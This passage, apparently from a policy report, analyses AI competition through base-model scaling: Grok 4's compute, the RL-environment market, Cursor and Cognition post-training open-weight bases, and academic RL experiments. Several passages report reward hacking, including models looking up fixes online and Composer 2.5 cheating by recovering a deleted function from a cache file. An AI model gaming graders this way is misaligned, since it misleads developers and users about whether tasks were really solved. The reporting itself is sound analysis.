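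Suppose Grok 2 took one unit of compute, Grok 3's pretraining took ten, and Grok 4 took ten units each for pretraining and RL. Grok 3 used a tenth as much RL compute as Grok 4, so its total would be 11 units, compared with 20 for Grok 4. Grok 4 would then have used less than twice as much compute as Grok 3 and about 20 times as much as Grok 2. Musk's figure would be right only if xAI had also greatly increased its pretraining compute, or if he was counting something else. Ba's claim can't be checked, because rivals don't publish their RL compute.

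Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, but warns that the estimate depends largely on vague statements by xAI. That is equivalent to running 200,000 chips for 51 days. At 40 per cent of the chips' rated speed, the total would be about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, well within the range for GPT-4.5. The true figure may be lower, because chips are idle for much of an RL run while the slowest attempts finish. If xAI used half the hours for RL, that stage took more than 800 times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek reported for R1.

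The result was a model about as good as the best of its rivals. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index:

| Model | Release | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 148.8 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 146.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 149.9 |

Epoch's margin of error for Grok 4 runs from 144.6 to just under 150, so the index can't reliably separate it from most of the others. xAI's own results were more favourable. Grok 4 scored 15.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the visual puzzles that o1 had struggled with, against about 8.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4. In a simulated vending-machine business, it ended with an average of $4,694, compared with $2,077 for Opus 4. For programming, xAI reported results on competition problems, where RL tends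 to work best, rather than on SWE-bench Verified.

Transformer reports that Grok 4 was not judged markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which it describes as smaller models. It also reports that some people suspect xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result. If so, the approach worked fairly well, since xAI had drawn level in about two years with companies that had been training large models for much longer.

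Grok 4 is an early test of Amodei's prediction that the field would thin out once companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars on RL. Half of Epoch's estimate is about $245 million, so xAI seems to have reached that level by July 2025, apparently before anyone else. It did not pull away from its competitors. OpenAI released GPT-5 a month later, probably with less training compute than GPT-4.5. This suggests that a lead in RL compute is not enough to thin the field, though one early case can't refute the prediction, and the thinning may come later.

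### The market for tasks

More RL compute is useful only if the model has worthwhile tasks to train on. For pretraining, every developer could start from much the same internet data, but RL needs tasks, each with an instruction and a way of grading the result, and environments where the model can carry them out. An environment might be a copy of a travel website where the model has to find the cheapest listing for certain dates, or a software project with a bug and tests that a correct repair should pass.

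Barber and Denain asked 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers about this market in early 2026, and collected rough prices:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| Ordinary task | $200 to $2,000 |
| Unusually complex programming task | about $20,000, but rare |
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Typical contract | often six or seven figures per quarter |
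| Exclusive rights | four to five times the non-exclusive price |

Developers will pay this much for a task partly because they spend so much on the compute to train on it. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, August 2025) predicted that within a year each attempt at a task would use about 500,000 tokens. At Grok 4's price of $15 per million tokens, 64 attempts would cost $480, and using the task in five training runs would bring the total to $2,400. At that level of spending, it would be foolish to save a few hundred dollars on the task, since a badly designed one wastes the whole sum.

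Their company, Mechanize, sells expensive environments, so they have an interest in that conclusion. They attribute the figure of 64 attempts to DeepSeek's work on R1, but DeepSeek's paper gives 16, which would reduce the total to $600. Grok 4's price also includes whatever profit xAI makes, so it overstates the cost to a developer with spare chips. Even so, $600 is within the range that Barber and Denain's sources quoted for a task, so the argument still holds at the prices developers were already paying.

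More than 35 companies had started selling environments by January 2026, according to Kourabi and Patel. Most had fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Older firms such as Surge and Mercor supply the doctors, lawyers and accountants who write tasks and decide what counts as a good answer. Barber and Denain's sources said the main difficulty was producing more tasks without lowering their quality, and one complained of many useless environments built on hastily made, buggy websites.

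The grader's quality matters because RL rewards whatever the grader accepts. A model can exploit this to earn rewards without solving the task, which is called reward hacking. For example, it might find the solution online, or look up a later version of a program in which someone has already fixed the bug. Builders have to test a grader many times to rule out such tricks. Anthropic had a similar problem, and says that its Claude 4 models are 65 per cent less likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to take shortcuts on tasks susceptible to them.

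A task also has to suit the model's ability. Several of Barber and Denain's sources wanted the model to succeed at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time, and one said that a developer might drop a task once the success rate reached about 70 per cent. This gives a developer with a strong base model an advantage that money alone won't remove. A weaker model may never solve a task that a strong one solves three times in a hundred, and so learn nothing from it. A follower that bought the leader's tasks would therefore still need easier ones first. One founder said that companies behind the frontier were more interested in training on examples of successful work than in RL, because large-scale RL is hard to set up.

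Exclusive contracts, in which a seller agrees not to supply the same environment to anyone else, can add to the leaders' advantage. Kourabi and Patel report that Anthropic is often a new company's first customer, offers it an exclusive contract and sometimes advises it on how to build environments. They think Anthropic buys from more than a dozen suppliers, probably to create competition and bring prices down. OpenAI uses fewer suppliers and is building its own team to produce the data, as xAI has done from the start. Barber and Denain give three reasons for doing the work in-house: it avoids paying the supplier's margin, it hides what the company is training for, and the company already has expertise in some fields, such as AI research. All three favour developers large enough to employ such a team.

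Secrecy also drove customers away from Scale AI, a data supplier with more than $1.4 billion in revenue in 2024. After Meta took over most of the company in 2025, much of its business went elsewhere. Several of Meta's rivals stopped buying because their orders would have shown Meta what they were working on. Dataconomy reports that Scale lost important contracts with Google and OpenAI and began building environments to stay competitive.

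A rival can still build a similar environment, and public code is a cheap source of programming tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a project that started with 450,000 proposed changes to public programs and filtered them automatically. The filter kept a change only if it made at least one failing test pass without breaking any test that already passed. This left 21,336 tasks, fewer than one in twenty. At $200 to $2,000 each, the 24,667 tasks that DeepSeek took from GitHub for V3.2 would have cost about $5 million to $49 million, or roughly one to nine times DeepSeek's stated cost for training V3.

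Private code is harder to get. Kourabi and Patel believe demand for it is so strong that buyers are acquiring failed start-ups just for their code. Large product companies can also use data from their own products. Google owns Docs, Sheets and Maps, knows how hundreds of millions of people use them, and has made it harder for outsiders to collect data from products such as Gmail. A company doesn't need a better base model to get such data, though in practice the two often go together.

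Tasks are still much cheaper than chips. The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year. Barber and Denain compare this with the roughly $19 billion they say OpenAI was projected to spend on research and training compute in 2026. A well-funded entrant could probably afford a good set of tasks before it could afford the compute to use them as heavily as OpenAI does. But a shortage of tasks limits even a company with plenty of chips, which may partly explain why Grok 4 gained so little from its enormous RL run.

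### Scale, skill and timing

The simplest reading of the three cases is that a developer lost little in this period by not enlarging its base model. Anthropic's models were among the best at programming, on training budgets of perhaps a tenth of xAI's or less. Meta used well above the usual level of compute to train a model that it did not release. Meta and xAI both kept scaling, and neither opened a clear lead.

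But the companies also differed in experience. Anthropic's founders had worked on scaling laws at OpenAI, and the company had been training frontier models for years. xAI was new, and it may have needed several times as much compute to reach the same level. Josh You told Transformer that the big developers were putting a great deal of compute into experiments to find the best training methods. A company that had run fewer of these experiments would get less from each chip. Comparing xAI with Anthropic therefore shows only the combined effect of xAI's scale and inexperience. To measure the value of scale alone, we would need to know what Anthropic could have done with Grok 4's budget, or how Grok 4 would have turned out on a base a tenth of the size.

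The answer also depends on the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out more than two months after Grok 4 and scored slightly lower on Epoch's general index, though the difference is well within the margin of error. On that index alone, there is little sign that Anthropic chose better, except that it probably spent less. Google, which had both scale and experience, later gained from larger pretraining runs, which is another reason not to conclude that scale had stopped working.

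xAI's case bears most directly on a legal cap. A limit of 10^26 FLOP on pretraining would probably have left o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone, but it might well have blocked Grok 3. If xAI is an entrant, then it is one that caught up by spending more on pretraining than the leaders did, and a cap would have closed that route. It would still have been free to train a base up to the limit and to spend as much as it liked on RL. Whether that would have been enough depends on how well xAI could have made up for a smaller base with better methods, which was the part of the work at which it was reportedly weakest.

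## Cursor and Cognition, which trained on other firms' models

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Cognition makes Devin, an agent that works on software by itself, and later bought Windsurf, an editor that competes with Cursor. Both companies sold tools that ran on other developers' models. On 29 October 2025, each released a coding model that it had trained with RL, but unlike xAI, neither had built its own base model.

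If a company can do well by post-training another firm's base model, owning a base model gives an incumbent less protection under a cap. However, most of the evidence comes from after the slowdown. Only the first two models below came out in 2025, both in the last weeks of the year.

| Model | Release | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 (Cursor) | October 2025 | not named, probably open-weight |
| SWE-1.5 (Cognition) | October 2025 | open-weight, not named |
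| Composer 1.5 (Cursor) | by March 2026 | not named, probably open-weight |
| SWE-1.6 preview (Cognition) | March 2026 | same as SWE-1.5 |
| Composer 2 (Cursor) | March 2026 | Kimi K2.5, confirmed |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor) | May 2026 | Kimi K2.5, confirmed |

### What the companies disclosed

Cursor's announcement of Composer 1 did not say where the base model came from, as Willison (2025) notes in *Composer*. He quotes Cursor researcher Sasha Rush's reply to a direct question about it: "Our primary focus is on RL post-training." Rush did deny a rumour that an earlier preview model used xAI's Grok. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* later mentioned the open-source base of "earlier Composer models", so Composer 1 probably had one too, but this is an inference.

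eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* points out that Composer 2's launch post didn't name a base model either. According to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, a developer found a reference to Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's open-weight model, in responses from Cursor's API. Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger then acknowledged the omission. Willison (2026) reproduces a statement from Moonshot saying that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. Without the developer's discovery, many people might have taken Composer 2 as proof that a small company could reach the frontier with its own base model.

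Cognition was more open about building on another firm's model but never said whose. *Introducing SWE-1.5* (Teo, Jha and colleagues) says only that the company chose "a strong open-source model" after careful testing, and that SWE-1.5 has hundreds of billions of parameters.

### From Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2

Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says Cursor picked the model for its knowledge of code, its ability to predict Cursor's own code and how efficiently it ran. Cursor continued the pretraining, mostly on code, and then applied RL.

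To check whether the first stage was worthwhile, Cursor made three versions of a smaller Alibaba model with different amounts of extra pretraining, then put each through the same RL run. The better a version predicted code before RL, the higher its reward afterwards. This supports the view that a better base leads to a better final model, though it doesn't show whether RL widened the gap.

The RL tasks ran in copies of real Cursor sessions, with the same tools that customers' agents use. Cursor rewarded working code, good style and clear communication, and penalised wasted effort, most heavily on easy tasks. On long jobs, the model summarised its progress and continued from the summary. The final reward applied to the summaries too, so the model learned to include the details it would need later.

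Cursor also removed the division by the standard deviation from the formula DeepSeek used for R1. Suppose all 16 attempts at a task succeed, and 15 earn a reward of 1 while a slightly tidier one earns 1.01. DeepSeek's formula gives the tidier attempt an advantage of 3.87, more than twice what a correct answer gets when only four of the 16 are right. Without the division, its advantage is about 0.009, so a trivial difference in style no longer outweighs solving a hard problem.

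Some researchers suspect that RL only makes a model choose more reliably among solutions its base model could already find. Cursor reports that both the average attempt and the best of several attempts improved during training, which suggests that the model learned something new from RL. If so, building on another firm's base model limits a company less than those researchers' view implies. However, this evidence comes from Cursor's own tests.

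Cursor's training took far more compute than a light adjustment would have. Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that about a quarter of the compute in the final model came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor's own training. Digital Applied (2026), a web agency's guide, puts Kimi's training data at 15.5 trillion tokens. The base would then have taken about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than DeepSeek's V3 by the same rule of thumb, and by Robinson's fraction Cursor would have added about 9 × 10^24. Both figures are rough, and they would be higher if Moonshot trained on more data. Cursor didn't say how much of its compute was for continued pretraining, which a cap might count, and how much was for RL.

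### How Composer compared with frontier models

CursorBench is Cursor's own test, SWE-bench Multilingual covers code repairs in several programming languages, and Terminal-Bench covers command-line work. The scores below are percentages from Cursor's report, with the other developers' own figures in brackets. The prices, in dollars per million input and output tokens, come from *Cursor’s new coding model rides on Kimi K2.5*.

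| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 | – |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) | – |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 | $0.50 / $2.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) | $5 / $25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) | $2.50 / $15 |

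On CursorBench, Composer 2 beat Kimi K2.5 by 25 points and Claude Opus 4.6 by three, at a tenth of Opus's price. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it barely beat Moonshot's reported score for Kimi. The improvement over Kimi was larger on the test more like Cursor's product, as one would expect from a specialised model.

Cursor has an interest in promoting its own benchmark, but it has a reasonable case that the benchmark is closer to real work. Cursor took the tasks from its engineers' coding sessions. The typical solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with seven to ten on the two versions of SWE-bench that Cursor examined, and the instructions are much shorter and vaguer.

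Composer 1.5 reportedly used about 20 times as much RL compute as Composer 1, apparently on the same base, and gained six points on CursorBench. Composer 2 gained another 17, but Cursor had also added continued pretraining and perhaps changed the base, so the larger gain can't all be attributed to RL. The comparison is weak evidence that Cursor was getting less from RL alone and needed a better base to make faster progress.

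Cursor built Composer 2.5 from the same Kimi checkpoint. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says the model was trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. For one type of task, an agent deleted a feature from a working program, and the model had to rebuild it so that the original tests passed. The model sometimes cheated, in one case by recovering part of a deleted function from a leftover cache file.

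*Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*, in The Decoder, reports that 85 per cent of the compute budget went to Cursor's additional training and RL. If the base model accounts for the other 15 per cent, Cursor's own training used nearly twice as much compute for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2.

handyai, in *Model Drop*, lists the results. Composer 2.5 scored 79.8 per cent on SWE-bench Multilingual, between GPT-5.5 at 77.8 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.5. On Terminal-Bench it was level with Opus but 13 points behind GPT-5.5. There is some outside confirmation that the model is good. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third on its index of coding agents. Its standard price was still $0.50 and $2.50.

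### Cognition's models on a fixed base

Cognition marketed SWE-1.5 mainly for its speed. The chip company Cerebras ran it at up to 950 tokens a second, which Cognition said was 13 times as fast as Claude Sonnet 4.5. The launch announcement gives no price per token.

Cognition's next model, SWE-1.6, is a better test of what RL can do with a borrowed base, because it has the same base as SWE-1.5. Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026) say in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* that Cognition refined its RL methods, added many more training environments and expanded its infrastructure to allow about a hundred times as much compute. Aigazine reports that SWE-1.5 scored 40.1 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, and that the preview of SWE-1.6 scored 51.7. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex 56.8.

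Cognition gained nearly 12 points without changing the base model, a substantial improvement that brought it within about five points of the best model in the comparison. But Cognition found that the new model spent too long reasoning, checked its work too much and ran so many commands that users would have to keep approving them. The model was still a preview, and Cognition hoped to fix these problems with further training.

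### What a product contributes

Kourabi and Patel argue that good data from users lets Cursor and Windsurf post-train competitive models without the resources of a large AI developer. The companies' own accounts suggest that this data mainly helps them decide which tasks to build. Cursor matched its mix of training tasks to the most common uses of its product. Cognition built its tasks by hand to resemble the work it saw in Devin and Windsurf, with help from senior engineers. It ran ordinary tests, graded code quality against written criteria, and had an agent try out the finished program in a browser. Experts then tried to fool the graders so that Cognition could close the loopholes.

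Cursor and Cognition also got much of their RL infrastructure from their products. Cursor ran its training environments on the system that runs customers' cloud agents, and Cognition adapted the system behind Devin. An incumbent with a popular coding tool, such as Anthropic with Claude Code, has the same advantages and its own base model.

Neither company had a small budget. Cognition trained its models on thousands of Nvidia's GB200 chips. According to IDC's *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026), Cursor had reported annualised revenue of nearly $2.6 billion by June 2026. A new company with the same open-weight base but no customers could not easily have copied either company.

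Both companies also needed other developers to keep publishing strong base models. Moonshot can't take back weights already downloaded, but it could keep its next model private or release it on stricter terms. Under a freeze, Cursor could keep using Kimi K2.5, and its competitive position would depend partly on how far the best published base model trailed the incumbents' private ones.

### SpaceX and the threat to Cursor's access

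When Cursor released Composer 2.5, it said it was training a much larger model with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI unit, from scratch rather than from another firm's base model, using ten times as much total compute. On the rough figures above, that would be about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. SpaceX had merged with xAI in February 2026, so it had the chips Cursor lacked. Fortune (2026) says that SpaceX wanted a coding agent to compete with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

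SpaceX secured an option to buy Cursor in April and announced in June that it would pay $60 billion in stock. Shah and Kalia report that it completed the purchase in August. By then it had released Grok 4.5. Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, describes it as the first model SpaceX trained with Cursor. Judging by the timing, this is probably the model Cursor had announced in May. Cursor's decision to seek its own base model is some of the best evidence that owning one still matters, since the company had already gone further than most with another company's model.

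Cursor also depended on other developers, including OpenAI, for models that its customers could choose from, and the purchase put this supply at risk. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide future ones. It said it could not trust SpaceX to respect its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. OpenAI's agreement with Cursor allowed it to cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership.

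OpenAI also sells Codex, which competes directly with Cursor. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the decision had turned access to models into a competitive weapon. Programmers could still have used supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own accounts.

OpenAI never carried out the threat. On 12 November it extended access temporarily. On 30 November SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build, and Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the product still offered models from Anthropic and Google. Two days later OpenAI agreed to keep supplying its models and to add the GPT-6 family. According to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), the new contract has stronger rules on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs.

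OpenAI did not explain the change. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays guesses from TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock market listing and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centre space to OpenAI. An independent Cursor would have had no data centres to offer, but OpenAI would also have had less reason to cut it off.

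## Experiments that apply reinforcement learning to different bases

The company cases can't show what a base model contributes on its own. xAI had a larger base than most of its rivals but less experience, and Cursor may have changed its base at the same time as its training methods. Academic researchers can run the same RL on several bases and compare the results, which companies rarely have a reason to do in public. The academic models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and most of the tests are in mathematics.

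The experiments mostly suggest that RL widens the gap between strong and weak bases. They also suggest that an entrant can fix some of a base's weaknesses for very little money.

### What RL adds to a base

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its old ones more reliably. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. An ordinary test score is pass@1. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

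Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves problem A on 10 per cent of attempts and problem B on 1 per cent. After RL, it solves A on 90 per cent of attempts and never solves B.

| Attempts allowed (k) | Base model, pass@k | After RL, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 16 | 48% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

RL has made this imaginary model eight times better in ordinary use, but the model can no longer solve a problem that it sometimes solved before.

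Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They compared bases with their RL-trained versions in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The mathematics bases were mainly Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, plus Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The RL versions won at one attempt, and the bases overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds. In one experiment, the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

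| RL steps | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. An RL-trained version of it solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

With so many attempts, a model can get a right answer by luck, so the researchers read the base model's reasoning on the AIME problems it solved least often. Of seven such problems, five had at least one sound solution and one was unclear. The pattern also held in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible.

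Yue and colleagues concluded that the base sets the limit on what current RL can achieve. That would favour incumbents, since a company with a weak base could never catch one with a strong base that did RL equally well. But after 450 steps of RL, the model solved only 28 per cent of problems at the first attempt, while its base could solve 69 per cent given enough tries. All six RL algorithms they tried left a gap of more than 40 points. Lucky guesses inflate the 69 per cent, but neither company is likely to be near its limit, so an entrant with better RL could still overtake an incumbent with a better base.

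Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported the opposite result in *ProRL* (2025) after running RL for much longer. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues write in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) that the Nvidia team used 16,000 GPU-hours to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks, and found solution strategies that its base lacked.

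*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with ProRL, tested that claim more strictly. It gave the base and the ProRL models the same 3,404 questions, with between about 1,000 and 16,000 attempts at each. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the base never solved, but failed on 175 that the base solved at least once. In mathematics alone, it gained nine and lost 62. The base was a small model distilled from R1, so reinforcement learning may have had less left to add in mathematics than it would with an ordinary base.

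Developers still value RL because it can make a model much more likely to be right on the first attempt. In the same tests, ProRL solved a hard graph-colouring puzzle on the first attempt 96 per cent of the time, while its base model did so 12 per cent of the time. Both reached 100 per cent with 2,048 attempts, far more than ordinary use would allow.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues offered a way to reconcile the results. They applied the same RL, on 48,000 mathematics problems, to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base and to Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which had already had some post-training. Usually, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. But on BoxNet, a puzzle that Qwen had rarely solved, Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and its pass@1024 from 34 to 51 per cent. On the 2025 AIME, RL widened the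 range of problems that one model could solve and narrowed the other's. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training reversed the direction of the change on a programming test. Whether RL widens or narrows a model's range therefore depends on the base, the training problems and the test.

Cheng and colleagues also sorted Qwen's solutions to 240 questions by the strategy used. After RL, 12.7 per cent of the answers followed a strategy that had not appeared in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. These strategies may not be new to the model, because a sample of 16 answers can easily miss rare ones. A strategy that the base model uses once in a hundred attempts would be missing from 85 per cent of such samples. The researchers show mathematically that RL can widen a model's range at a given number of attempts just by making rare strategies common.

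How rare an ability is in the base model matters more for competition between companies than whether the ability counts as new. Suppose a strong base solves a task on 3 per cent of attempts and a weak one on 0.01 per cent. With groups of 16 attempts, as DeepSeek used for R1, the strong base produces at least one success in 39 per cent of groups, and the weak one in 0.16 per cent. The weak base's owner would have to run about 240 times as many groups to get one with a success to learn from. Both models might eventually learn the task through RL, but only the strong base's owner could afford the training.

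### Why some bases respond better

How well a base responds to RL depends on more than its size. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi and colleagues applied the same RL to two bases of about 3 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2. The models trained on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and Qwen improved far more than Llama.

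The researchers traced the difference to four habits: checking one's work, backing out of a failed approach, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the answer. Qwen already had these habits before RL, but Llama at first did not, so RL had less to reinforce in Llama. Qwen's advantage extends beyond one game. *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (2025) reports that Qwen also clearly beat Llama models of the same size after RL for using software tools.

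However, Qwen's improvements can be misleading. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that RL could substantially improve models such as Qwen2.5-Math even when the rewards were random or wrong. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes how such rewards work. A random reward gives each attempt a 1 or a 0 by coin toss, regardless of the answer. An inverted reward gives credit only for wrong answers. Another variant rewards the model for repeating its own most common wrong answer.

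A coin-toss reward contains no information about mathematics, so any improvement must come from something already in the base model or from a side effect of the training procedure. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the improvement to test questions that had leaked into Qwen's pretraining data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* likewise argues that RL can activate memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that contamination fully explains the effect, because the effect can be studied on data that is not among Qwen2.5-Math's listed training sources. It points instead to the limit that RL algorithms place on each update, which under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are.

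On either explanation, a jump in Qwen's mathematics score after RL doesn't prove that RL taught it anything. This hardly affects the finding of Yue and colleagues, who argue that RL adds little, but it weakens the claim that a cheap RL run can turn almost any small model into a good reasoner. Gandhi's result is probably less affected, because Countdown puzzles are easy to generate at random and a model can't have memorised most of them.

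### Whether a larger base learns more from the same RL

The most direct test of size comes from Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They ran the same RL on seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using about 50,000 mathematics problems. They measured each model's error, the share of 500 held-out problems that it got wrong, and found that it followed

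log(error) = −k(N) · log(C) + E(N)

where N is the number of parameters, C is the compute spent on RL, and E(N) sets the starting level. The slope k(N) measures how efficiently the model learns. If k is 0.1, ten times more RL compute cuts the error by about a fifth, and if k is 0.2, by more than a third. The slope itself depends on size:

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

K_max is the steepest possible slope, and a model with N₀ parameters learns at half that rate. A model with three times as many parameters reaches 75 per cent of the maximum, and one with nine times as many reaches 90 per cent. Larger models start ahead and learn faster, but each increase in size adds less to the speed of learning.

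In the experiments, this flattening became noticeable above 32 billion parameters. With the same RL compute, the 32-billion-parameter model at first outperformed the 72-billion one, because each training step used less compute and it could take more of them. But if the two bases were trained on the same amount of text, the larger took little more than twice the pretraining compute. Firm B's tenfold disadvantage in pretraining compute under the hypothetical freeze is closer to the difference between the 72-billion and 7-billion models, where the larger one learned clearly more efficiently.

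A base model can be too small to learn much from RL. *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* applied the same RL for tool use to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion, gained little, while the larger ones gained substantially. DeepSeek's early failures with small bases are consistent with this result.

Tan and colleagues repeated their experiment on Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and got curves of the same shape. But after the same RL, the largest Llama peaked at about 50 per cent on the held-out problems, compared with about 59 per cent for the largest Qwen, which is almost the same size. A regulator therefore couldn't determine a base's value from its parameter count.

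It is uncertain whether the flattening continues in frontier models. By the usual rule of thumb, pretraining the largest Qwen model took about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o. The study applied RL only to mathematics and only to dense models, which, unlike V3, use all their parameters for every token. RL on mathematics barely helped with programming or science, and it made larger models worse at logic puzzles.

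Khatri and colleagues made the best case that RL has a ceiling and that the base helps to set it. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments, including one run of 100,000 on an 8-billion-parameter model. They fitted the pass rate R to an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the pass rate near the start, A is the ceiling, and C is the compute used for RL. C_mid is the value of C at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises. If B is 2, the model makes 10 per cent of its possible gain by a third of C_mid and 90 per cent by three times C_mid, after which extra compute adds very little.

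The researchers ran the same RL on Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion parameters per token. It had a much higher performance ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model and surpassed that model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. If this held for companies, an entrant with the weaker base would need six times the incumbent's RL compute to reach a level at which the incumbent could still improve. But the two bases differed in design as well as size, so the difference in results can't be attributed to size alone.

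The ceiling also depends on how well a developer does RL. In one comparison, calculating the model's output probabilities at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 with the same base model. Larger batches and longer answers also raised it, and some methods that looked better in short runs ended up worse in long ones. A developer who can afford long test runs will learn such things sooner, but Khatri and colleagues published their findings, so any entrant can now use them.

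Shen, Li and colleagues fitted a single law to pretraining and RL in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). They found that a base with lower pretraining loss scores higher after the same amount of RL, and that a base pretrained on more data also improves faster as RL compute grows. This faster improvement is the clearest sign that RL widens an existing gap. They also found that RL mainly raises pass@1, while pass@k depends more on the scale of pretraining, which agrees with Yue and colleagues' view that breadth comes from the base.

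Shen and colleagues used their law to find the best split of a budget between pretraining and RL, and RL's share rose with the size of the budget. A pretraining cap would therefore hurt a developer with a large budget less than it would if the best share for pretraining were the same at every budget. But this result is an extrapolation to training runs that nobody carried out, and it may not hold at commercial scale.

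### Making up for a weaker base with inference

A developer with a weaker base can also let its model reason for longer. To study how much longer, Fernando Ruiloba Portilla (2026) grouped models by estimated training compute and compared the best scores in each group at different amounts of inference. The study, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, was part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates strict limits on training compute.

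Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to reach 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, while models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 25, but the two token counts differ by a factor of only 14. Both factors are within the range of 10 to 100 that he cites from earlier work by Villalobos and Atkinson.

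A smaller model uses less compute per token, which partly offsets its need for more tokens. If developers enlarge the model and the dataset in equal proportion, a base with a tenth of the training compute has about a third as many parameters and uses about a third as much compute per token. Generating 14 to 25 times as many tokens therefore takes roughly 4.5 to 8 times as much inference compute.

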